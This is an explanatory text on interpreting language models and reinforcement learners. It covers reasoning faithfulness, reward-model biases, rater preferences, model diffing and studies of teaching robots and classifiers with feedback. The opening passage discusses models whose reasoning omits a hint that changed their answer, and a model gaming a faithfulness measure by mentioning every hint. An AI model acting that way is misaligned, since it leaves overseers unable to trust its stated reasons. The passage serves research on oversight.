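Reading the reasoning also has practical advantages. It requires no access to the network or training in machine learning, and it can reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for. If a model writes that it is following the professor, that is useful evidence that the hint influenced its answer. If it doesn't mention the hint, that is much weaker evidence that the hint had no influence, and how weak depends on how often the model mentions hints that change its answers. Suppose a hint changed 300 of 1,000 answers, and the model never mentions a hint that made no difference.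 If it mentions the hint in 70 per cent of the changed answers, 790 answers contain no mention, and the hint changed 90 of those, or 11 per cent. If it mentions the hint in only 25 per cent, 925 answers contain no mention, and the hint changed 225 of those, or 24 per cent. The chance before reading the reasoning was 30 per cent, so in the second case the reader learns very little from the absence of a mention.

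Developers could train models to be more faithful, but they would have to reward a particular measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. For instance, a model rewarded for mentioning hints might learn to mention every hint, including those it ignored.

### What reward models favour

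A reward model returns a number without any reasoning, so researchers have to infer what it rewards from its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every possible one-token answer in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

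Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Both gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, including "homosexuals" in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where volunteers had ranked more than 7,000 things and people by choosing between pairs. "Black people" came about 200th in the volunteers' ranking but 6,591st on average in the models'. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training, but they did not test this.

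The volunteers were not a representative sample. Also, reward models normally score whole answers to ordinary requests, so a low score for a single word doesn't prove that the model would score a good answer lower for containing it. But it does give developers a possible bias to test for, for example by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the group they mention.

The reward models' preference for "love" or "freedom" came partly from the language models they were built on. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human comparisons with the same settings. The Llama versions still gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities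 they gave these words. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

Raters' preferences are a poor explanation for the Gemma model's high score for "love", because the same raters' choices led the Llama model to score a different word highest.

The original language model also affects the chatbot more directly. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. Under this penalty, the ideal result of training is

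π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives B with a probability of 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 0.23. It still usually gives the answer with the lower reward, so even a complete account of the reward model would not explain its choice.

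### What the raters rewarded

Developers can also examine the human comparisons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) introduces a method that finds patterns in them without anyone having to guess the patterns in advance. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture how the answers tend to differ. On average, about four apply to each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

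The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, which could help explain why a chatbot rarely expresses uncertainty. Jokes raised the chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

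The descriptions capture much, but not all, of what matters. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60 per cent of their explanations matched at least one of the features active for the pair being compared, against 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) had used language models to turn comparisons into written principles, but Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

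These correlations can mislead. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the researchers found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the raters apparently disliked digressions rather than environmentalism. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant. Explaining why raters choose as they do is a task for social research.

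For refusals, Movva and colleagues tested for causation as well as correlation. They took the LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winning and losing answers, and trained a new reward model. With 1,000 swaps, accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), and the model's other abilities did not get worse. This is good evidence that the raters' votes against refusals had made the original reward model unsafe.

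### Comparing a model before and after training

Another approach is to compare a language model's network before and after reinforcement learning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of two Qwen models, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised learning. Both copies were trained on the same data, which were mainly useful for mathematical reasoning. Both methods greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics, but its score on a test of common sense barely changed after reinforcement learning (from 77.6 to 76.1) and fell to 30.1 after supervised learning.

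To see what had changed inside, they trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two networks' activity with one shared set of features. Each feature has one set of output weights for the original model, w₀, and another for the trained model, w₁. The ratio

‖w₁‖ / (‖w₀‖ + ‖w₁‖)

is near 0 if the feature belongs only to the original, near 1 if it belongs only to the trained model, and 0.5 if both share it equally. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised learning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

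Shi and colleagues then identified features that had become more active, across all the tasks, on questions the model got right only after reinforcement learning. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the original model better. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the model partly by strengthening something it already had. The contrast with supervised learning is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from whose text the model learned from. Supervised training of this kind usually has a model copy another model's written solutions, whereas reinforcement learning rewards solutions the model produced itself.

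Such comparisons also need repeated training runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model several times by supervised learning, changing only the random seed. On one measure of internal structure, two of the trained models differed from each other by more than half as much as they differed from the original. A researcher with only one trained model could easily mistake an effect of the random seed for an effect of the training method.

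Developers can also compare two models by their answers alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests a method in which a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to the same prompts, groups them, and summarises each group as a claim that one model does something more than the other. These claims describe recurring behaviours, which Rachum and colleagues found other methods neglected. A developer might learn that a chatbot expresses doubt less often after training, then find in the preference data that raters penalised doubt. The developer could then retrain the chatbot with those comparisons relabelled to see whether the doubt returns.

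## Explaining a learner to the person teaching it

In interactive learning, the teacher sees how her input changes the model, whereas people who rate chatbot answers in bulk rarely do. An explanation that the teacher reads while teaching can affect her next input, which in turn changes the model.

Suppose the managers ask the receptionist to improve the trained delivery robot. She has a "good" button worth +1 and a "bad" button worth −1. The software totals her marks for each route in each situation and adds that total to the Q-value when the robot picks a route. From her desk she can see how long deliveries take, but not how often the robot hits people in the lobby. One busy morning she sees the robot take the longer route, through the corridor, and presses "bad". The corridor's value falls from 5 to 4, the same as the lobby's. The next busy morning the robot happens to take the corridor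 again, and she presses "bad" again. The corridor's value falls to 3, so the robot switches to the lobby, where it hits someone one time in five.

The first few crossings will probably encourage her. There is a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) that the first three all pass without a collision, and each parcel arrives three steps sooner than before. If she presses "good" each time, her marks alone raise the lobby's value to 7.

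She might not have pressed "bad" if a screen had shown that the corridor was 3 points worse for time but 4 points better for safety. The explanation "It took the corridor because the lobby was busy" is just as true, but she might have assumed that crowds only slow the robot down and pressed "bad" anyway. A teacher needs the facts that are relevant to her next input, especially those she cannot observe.

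### Correcting a classifier's reasons

Researchers worked out much of this for classifiers first. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe an approach in which the software explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation. They built it into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. For each message, it shows which words counted towards which folder and how much the size of the folders mattered. A separate chart has a pair of bars for every word the classifier uses, and the user can drag a bar up or down, remove a word or add one.

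The classifier estimates how likely each word is to appear in each kind of message. For word n and folder c the formula is

Pr(n | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in that folder's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which appear 100 times in the hockey messages, and 3 of those appearances are "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup). The probability of "stanley" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 100) = 0.036. If the user drags the word's bar up until its p is 9, the probability becomes (9 + 3) / (18 + 100) = 0.10. If the real counts later doubled and p stayed the same, the correction would have less effect, so EluciDebug increases p along with the counts.

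That detail follows one of Kulesza and colleagues' principles, that the software should always honour the user's feedback. They also want users to be able to undo any change and see its effects, however small. Explanations, in their view, should be accurate and complete without overwhelming anyone. These last aims conflict when a model uses thousands of words, so they simplified the model instead of the explanation. They started the classifier with only ten words, after tests showed that fifty gave no better results.

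Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. On average, the EluciDebug group labelled 47 messages, added about 34 words, removed 8 and made 18 adjustments, while the other group labelled 182 messages. The EluciDebug group's classifiers scored 0.85 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and the other group's scored 0.77. The EluciDebug group did not report a heavier workload.

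However, when the researchers retrained all the classifiers on every word in the messages people had labelled, the group that could only label scored higher than the EluciDebug group, 0.94 to 0.87. It was never ahead per action, but it had labelled far more messages. The tools for adjusting words seem to have distracted the EluciDebug group from labelling, and three of its members labelled no messages.

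Kulesza and colleagues also report that the EluciDebug group understood the classifier 52 per cent better. This figure probably overstates the benefit of the explanations, because only that group was given a chart of important words in the test, like the one in the program. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of correcting them, since one group could do both and the other could do neither.

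### CAIPI: right for the wrong reasons

EluciDebug needs a model whose settings correspond to words. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, present a method that works with any classifier. They call it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. It runs as a loop:

1. The software picks an unlabelled example, usually one the classifier is unsure about.
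2. It shows the user the example, the predicted label and the parts of the example that LIME finds most important.
3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have mattered. If both are right, she does nothing.
4. For each part she marked, the software makes copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
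5. It adds the example and the copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and starts again.

With the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a user who saw LIME highlight the snow under a correctly labelled wolf would mark the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI would then add copies of the photograph with the snow replaced, all labelled "wolf", so the classifier could no longer rely on snow to classify them correctly. A label alone could not have taught the classifier not to rely on snow, because the label was already correct.

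Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 pictures of clothes. They added a small patch to each picture. Its shade gave away the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network got 48 per cent of the test pictures right without corrections and 82 per cent with one altered copy of each training picture. These corrections came from a program that always marked exactly the right pixels, which real users would not do. In another test, the corrections had little effect on one type of classifier because it was poorly suited to learning rules that depend on only a few pixels.

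Only the test of trust involved real people. Seventeen students watched a simulated classifier learn a rule about tiny black-and-white images. In each of three sessions, it made the same five predictions, getting the first three wrong and the last two right. Without explanations, 35 per cent of the students believed it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65 per cent when the explanations eventually highlighted the correct pixels, and fell to 12 per cent when they kept highlighting the wrong ones. The students could use explanations to distinguish two learners with identical records, as a manager might want to do with our two robots.

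Applying CAIPI to the robot that avoids the lobby every morning creates a problem that is rare with classifiers. The receptionist could mark the time of day as irrelevant, and the software could copy a busy morning, change the time to evening and keep "corridor" as the right action. This works only if the corridor is also the better route on a busy evening. The label "wolf" stays correct when the snow is removed from the picture, but whether an action stays right in a changed situation depends on what would happen there. If the evening crowd stood still, the lobby might be safe, and the copies would teach the robot a mistake.

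### Explanations that pull the teacher along

In CAIPI, a person checks the model's reasons, which assumes that she can tell good reasons from bad ones. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested this with 36 people recruited online, who taught models to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, job and marital status. A third saw only these details and gave a label. Another third also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The rest saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most important details. Everyone answered 20 questions for each of two models, one that had barely started learning and one that had already been given 200 correct answers.

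The explanations did not make the models learn any better or worse, but they affected people differently depending on how well they knew the task, as measured by 20 practice questions beforehand. People who had done well in practice labelled more accurately when they saw the chart and the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. People who had done badly labelled less accurately with the chart, and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Psychologists call it anchoring when a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they are given. Each group had only 12 people, so the contrast between those who knew more and those who knew less rests on very few participants and needs repeating.

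The same explanations made people's overall trust more sensible. People who saw the charts trusted the beginner model less than the experienced one (2.4 against 3.0 on a five-point scale), while seeing only predictions did not have this effect. People who knew nothing about AI trusted the models very highly when they saw neither predictions nor explanations, and more moderately when they saw both. So an explanation can help someone recognize that a model is poor and still lead them to accept its next wrong answer, an effect that measuring only trust would miss.

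Anchoring is worse for a teacher than for a user, because a teacher who accepts a wrong prediction trains the model on its own mistake, while a user makes only one bad decision. The method for choosing questions increases the risk because it picks the cases the model is least sure about, which were often hard for people too. People who saw no predictions labelled 67 per cent of cases correctly when teaching the beginner model, but only 54 per cent when teaching the experienced one.

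### What does "bad" mean to an agent?

A press of the receptionist's button lacks the fairly clear meaning of a label. She might mean that the turn was wrong, that it was worse than usual, or that the robot should do something else next. Two well-known algorithms for learning from evaluative feedback interpret it differently.

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction:

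π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Ĥ(s, a) is the feedback the agent expects for action a in state s. TAMER does not add up feedback over later steps, because it assumes the trainer has already considered the consequences. After the trainer presses "bad" twice, the robot predicts −1 for the corridor. It still predicts 0 for the lobby, which she has never marked, so it takes the lobby. The collision penalty has no effect, because the basic version of TAMER learns only from the trainer. Later versions combine her feedback with the ordinary reward function, as Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

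MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH in 2017 on the view that people judge an action against how the learner currently behaves. COACH treats feedback as the action's advantage over what the agent does on average. The update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a | s)

where f is the feedback and θ stands for the policy's settings. Suppose the robot has one setting, its preference for the corridor, which starts at 0, so that it takes each route half the time. With α = 1, the first "bad" moves the setting to −0.5 and the chance of taking the corridor to 38 per cent. The second lowers it to 25 per cent.

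Both algorithms learn the wrong route here, but other habits of the trainer affect only one of them. Suppose she gave the lobby +0.5 early on, and gave the corridor +1 at first but only an occasional +0.2 once the robot took it reliably. TAMER's prediction for the corridor drifts down towards 0.2, and when it drops below 0.5 the robot switches to the lobby, although she never changed her mind. COACH treats +0.2 as mild approval, so the robot keeps taking the corridor. If a trainer instead presses "good" after every delivery, whichever route the robot took, TAMER learns to predict +1 for both routes and favours neither. COACH makes each route more likely whenever the robot takes it, so the policy can drift by chance until the robot always goes the same way.

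Software that treats her presses as ordinary rewards and adds them up over a run can fail in another way. If she presses "good" whenever the robot moves towards its destination and does nothing when it backs up, a robot that learned only from her could collect more reward by rolling back and forth than by delivering the parcel. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people's feedback created such cycles. Those people used rewards and punishments to communicate what they wanted, and apparently assumed the agent would understand them that way.

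An explanation for a teacher should include how the software interprets her feedback. "Press this when the robot does better than it usually does" would suit COACH, and "Press this whenever the robot does the right thing" would suit TAMER. If the button is marked only "good", she has to guess which meaning the software uses.

### How people teach with rewards

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied what people do when they have to guess. Eighteen people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. Sophie used Q-learning, and the task had about 10,000 possible states. The teachers could send only rewards, not instructions. They used the mouse to give rewards between −1 and +1, either in general or for a particular object by clicking on it.

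The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. They could not have been praising something Sophie had done, because no useful step of the recipe leaves an empty bowl there. They presumably meant "pick that up", but the algorithm could only treat the reward as feedback on what Sophie had just done. Similarly, a receptionist who pressed "good" at the junction to mean "yes, go down there" might teach the robot to stop and wait.

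About 70 per cent of the rewards people gave were positive, and most people gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right. Perhaps they wanted to encourage Sophie. They may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

The teachers changed their methods as they came to understand Sophie better. Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even when nothing happened immediately. Unfortunately, Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. The instructions had also wrongly told people that if they rewarded a particular object, Sophie would take the reward to be about that object. The algorithm ignored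 which object they clicked on, and many people wasted effort on these rewards, stopping only after they found by trial and error that the choice of object made no difference.

The researchers then changed Sophie to suit its teachers. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to suggest the next action, and reported that Sophie learned significantly better. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising the pair's 2008 paper *Teachable Robots*, says Sophie needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task. In another experiment, Sophie looked at objects before using them, and looked for longer when it was less certain what to do. People then gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not. When Sophie began to undo actions that earned a negative reward, people felt less ignored and it learned faster.

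A pause before acting is a very small explanation, but it reaches the teacher at the right moment and requires no reading. The delivery robot could pause at the junction, where its values for a busy lobby differ by only a point. The receptionist would notice and step in, but she would probably send it through the lobby because she does not know about the collisions. Showing uncertainty draws a teacher's attention to the decisions where her help matters most, but does not give her the knowledge to make them well.

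MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* recommends that a robot also use gaze to show people what it is about to do. The receptionist could then object before the robot entered the lobby, instead of marking the turn afterwards.

### What people infer by watching

Teachers form ideas about a learner even if nobody explains it to them. Those ideas are hard to study during teaching, because a teacher's feedback changes the behaviour she is trying to understand. Hilpert and colleagues therefore asked people to imagine being the teacher but only let them watch. They first interviewed nine people who watched a Q-learning agent cross a frozen lake on a small grid. Then 34 others watched videos of two simulated robots and answered written questions. One robot cleaned up dirt without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw clips from early, middle and late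 in training.

People judged progress fairly well. Their ratings rose over time and correctly reflected that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other robot faster later. They were less reliable about what the robots were learning and how. The researchers sorted participants' comments into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One interviewee thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards did not include safety. Others thought the robots learned by reasoning, for example by dividing a room into quadrants and working through them, but the cleaning robot had only a table of Q-values.

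These mistakes would matter in teaching. If the receptionist believed that the delivery robot cared about safety in general, she might assume that it would never take a dangerous route, however often she marked the safe one "bad". But the robot would go through the lobby as soon as that route scored higher than the safe one.

The study is weaker evidence that people naturally think in terms of these four themes. The questionnaire asked about each theme directly (for example, what goals the robot had), and the interviews asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". People may have described goals and thoughts partly because the wording implied they existed. Still, the interviews suggest that showing the training in short clips is a simple way to learn what a teacher believes. People who watched clips made about three times as many comments as those who watched without a break.

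### When to explain, and how much

Retzlaff and colleagues divide an agent's life cycle into four stages and argue that people need different explanations at each. The table summarizes their recommendations, which they based on a reading of the literature rather than a comparison with users.

| Stage | What people do | Main audience | What explanations should be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Define states, actions and rewards | Reinforcement learning specialists | Comparable between versions, with both a quick overview and full detail |
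| Learning | Give feedback, advice and demonstrations | Experts in the task, with specialists | Quick and in the teacher's own terms |
| Evaluation | Test limits and decide whether the agent is ready | Experts in the task, with specialists | Summaries of behaviour that also work for large models |
| Deployment | Work alongside the agent | End users | Fast, brief and unobtrusive |

The receptionist is at the learning stage, where a long explanation would interrupt the teaching it is meant to help. It is less clear how early in that stage explanations should start. Retzlaff and colleagues cite a warning from Glanois and colleagues that explanations of a barely trained network make little sense, because the network does not yet behave coherently. Teso and Kersting likewise suggest waiting a few rounds. But in *Explainable Active Learning*, people learned from the beginner model's explanations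 not to trust it. An explanation that looks senseless may accurately reflect how the model works at that point, and hiding it would remove a useful warning.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest when teachers know too little to recognise a bad reason. Another option is to ask for the teacher's judgement before showing her the model's. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* proposes this as a remedy for anchoring but does not test it. The receptionist would press "bad", see "3 points slower, 4 points safer", and then confirm or withdraw her mark. This takes longer, so it might be worth reserving for marks that would change the robot's route. Before applying her marks, the software could have detected that her first "bad" would produce a tie and her second would reverse the order.

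Detailed explanations can also burden the person teaching. In the income study, people who saw explanations tended to report a higher workload, and the increase was clear among those with some experience of AI, who may have examined the charts more closely. Explanations also reduced satisfaction among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. EluciDebug showed much more information but had no measurable effect on workload. This may be because its users chose which messages to look at and saw the results of their corrections, whereas people in the income study had to assess an explanation for each of 40 cases, and their written feedback did not change the model.

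### Should the teacher be able to correct the explanation?

People who can comment on an explanation often try to correct it. In the income study, they left 258 comments on the charts, and a little over half contained usable feedback. In most of those, people asked for a detail to count for more or less, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In others, they asked to remove a detail, especially race or gender, or said that two details should be considered together. They usually mentioned only one detail and hardly ever gave a number. People who saw predictions without charts wrote mostly about occupation, so the charts had drawn attention to reasons people would otherwise have overlooked.

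Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, survey what software can do with such corrections. These are four of the options they list:

| The teacher sees | She can | The software then | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each input counts | Raise or lower it | Changes the model's settings | EluciDebug |
| Which inputs led to one prediction | Mark some as irrelevant | Adds altered copies to the data | CAIPI |
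| Which training examples led to it | Correct a wrong label | Retrains on the corrected data | CINCER |
| Rules that describe the model | Rewrite a rule | Adjusts the model's output to fit | Overlay |

The last option leaves the model unchanged, so its reasons and its outputs may no longer match. An explanation of the model alone would then be wrong about the whole system.

Agents can also learn from corrections of this kind. Retzlaff and colleagues describe work by Karalus and Lindner in which a trainer who gives negative feedback can add a situation where the same action would have been right. If the robot went through a busy lobby, the receptionist could press "bad" and add that the route would have been fine if the lobby had been empty. The robot would then learn about two situations from one mistake. In the experiments, this kind of feedback made learning considerably faster.

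Whether she should also be able to edit the robot's explanation of its choice depends on which part she wants to change. If she thinks the managers exaggerate the importance of speed, she disagrees with them about priorities, and someone has to settle that. But the safety figure of −4 combines a priority (the penalty of 20) with a fact (the 0.2 chance of a collision). If she changed it to −2 because she had never seen a collision, the lobby's value would rise from 4 to 6 and the robot would go through the crowd. Always honouring feedback suits an email program, where the user decides what belongs in her folders. When she corrects a fact about a shared lobby, the software should check the correction against the robot's records before acting on it.

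Being able to correct a system may not make people trust it more. Teso and colleagues expect greater control to increase satisfaction. But a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, cited by Wondimu and colleagues, found that giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system was improving. People may notice more errors because they are looking for them. A fall in trust during teaching is therefore poor evidence that the explanations have failed.

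### Explanations that go out of date

The model in the income study retrained after every answer, so each chart described a model that was about to change. A few participants noticed, and one complained that the weights jumped back and forth for the same job. EluciDebug shows the teacher what her last input did by marking every number that has just gone up or down with an arrow and shading messages whose predicted folder has changed. An explanation of the current model alone would not show this.

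Feedback can go out of date too. Sophie kept moving while its teachers adjusted their rewards with the mouse, so a reward could arrive after the action it was meant for. A robot that drives through a building has the same problem, and a teacher who stops to read an explanation will respond even later. The software can reduce this problem by attaching her response to the moment the explanation describes, instead of to what the robot is doing when she responds.

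Undoing a correction is also harder with an agent than with an email classifier. Suppose the receptionist learns about the collisions and withdraws her two marks, which returns the corridor's value to 5. By then the robot, still learning with α = 0.1, has crossed the busy lobby three times without hitting anyone. Its estimate for the lobby has risen from 4 to 4.4, 4.76 and then 5.08, so it still prefers the lobby even though none of her marks remain. To restore the old behaviour, the software would have to save the robot's estimates from before her first mark and restore them too, or send the robot through the lobby until its estimate for the lobby fell, causing more collisions.

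## Testing whether explanations help people

The receptionist might withdraw her mark after reading "3 points slower, 4 points safer", or she might misread the numbers and press "bad" again. Researchers can find out only by watching people use the explanation, and few do. Saulières examined 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning from 2024 or earlier. Only 55 ran a user study, and the same number compared their method with another explanation method. Milani and colleagues had earlier found a similar share of user studies, 16 in 74 papers.

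Many user studies only ask for people's opinions of an explanation, such as whether it was clear or satisfying. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that opinions cannot show whether an explanation works. They want researchers to measure what people can do with it.

### How to set up a test

A test needs a task with a checkable answer. Gyevnar and Towers describe tasks for debugging, where a developer investigates an agent, and for teaming, where a person works alongside one. The table applies their main measures to the delivery robot.

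| Measure | Question about the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it turn? | People may guess right, and the explanation must not mention the turn |
| Overall goal | Which of these reward functions did the managers use? | Someone has to train a separate robot for each |
| Next sub-goal | Where is it heading now? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
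| Counterfactual | What change would send it through the lobby? | A counterfactual explanation gives the answer away |
| Joint performance | How many parcels do a porter and the robot deliver together? | A team can do well without explanations |
| Conflict | How often do they block each other? | Hard to measure |

The choice of test situations matters as much as the choice of measure. For example, one manager may think the robot responds to crowds, while another thinks it goes by the time of day. Both may answer every question correctly unless at least one question is about an unusual day, such as a morning with an empty lobby.

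What a test measures also depends on whether people can still see the explanation when they answer. In the *ReShap* study (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), participants get a readable copy of an agent's policy and use it to predict what the agent will do. This tests whether people can follow the copy, but not whether they would remember it afterwards.

The test also needs a control group that gets no explanation. A visitor who already assumes that robots avoid crowds would predict every turn of the trained robot correctly, and without a control group, researchers would wrongly credit the explanation. A second control group can get an explanation with no useful content, such as "It turned because its policy selected the corridor". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, call such explanations placebic, after the placebo pill. People who got useful explanations did better on objective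 tests of their understanding than people who got placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

Participants should resemble the people the explanation is for, and there should be enough of them to detect an improvement. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 70 per cent, and each person answers one question. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

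Researchers should record accuracy, confidence and satisfaction separately. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used different people for different measures. Fifty people wrote directions to help a partner find treasure on a map, and another 50 rated how helpful the directions were. A further 50 searched for the treasure without directions, and 150 searched with them. Because the raters did not search, their ratings could not depend on whether they had found the treasure.

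### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show how much reward of each type the agent expects from each action. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

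The researchers built a simple war game in which the agent attacked one of four targets each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and gave their reasons. They then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation, which could therefore help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent works.

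The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars had significantly better mental models than the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). These results do not show that people need both kinds. With only about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from reward bars alone, and the researchers did not report directly comparing the group that saw only reward bars with the group that saw both.

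The written descriptions also suggest what each explanation was good for. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked allies at random to explore. All eight had seen the reward bars, compared with about half of all participants. If the bars made no difference, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 256. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps, but a split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

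The results for predictions were less favourable. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and no explanation was best throughout. At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for improvement. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

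Using both explanations also took a lot of effort. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the sum of the times each added alone. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. If the researchers had collected only the final descriptions, they would have favoured showing people both explanations, but with only the predictions they might have favoured showing neither.

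### Guessing a Ms. Pacman agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The first agent earned rewards for eating dots, and the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible. The third earned a reward for every step it survived. The fourth was penalized for every step, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

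The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a situation in the game with an explanation, and participants chose one of the four goals. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. They also rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
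| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Someone who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time. To judge how far a result could differ from this by luck, we can calculate the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation:

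√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

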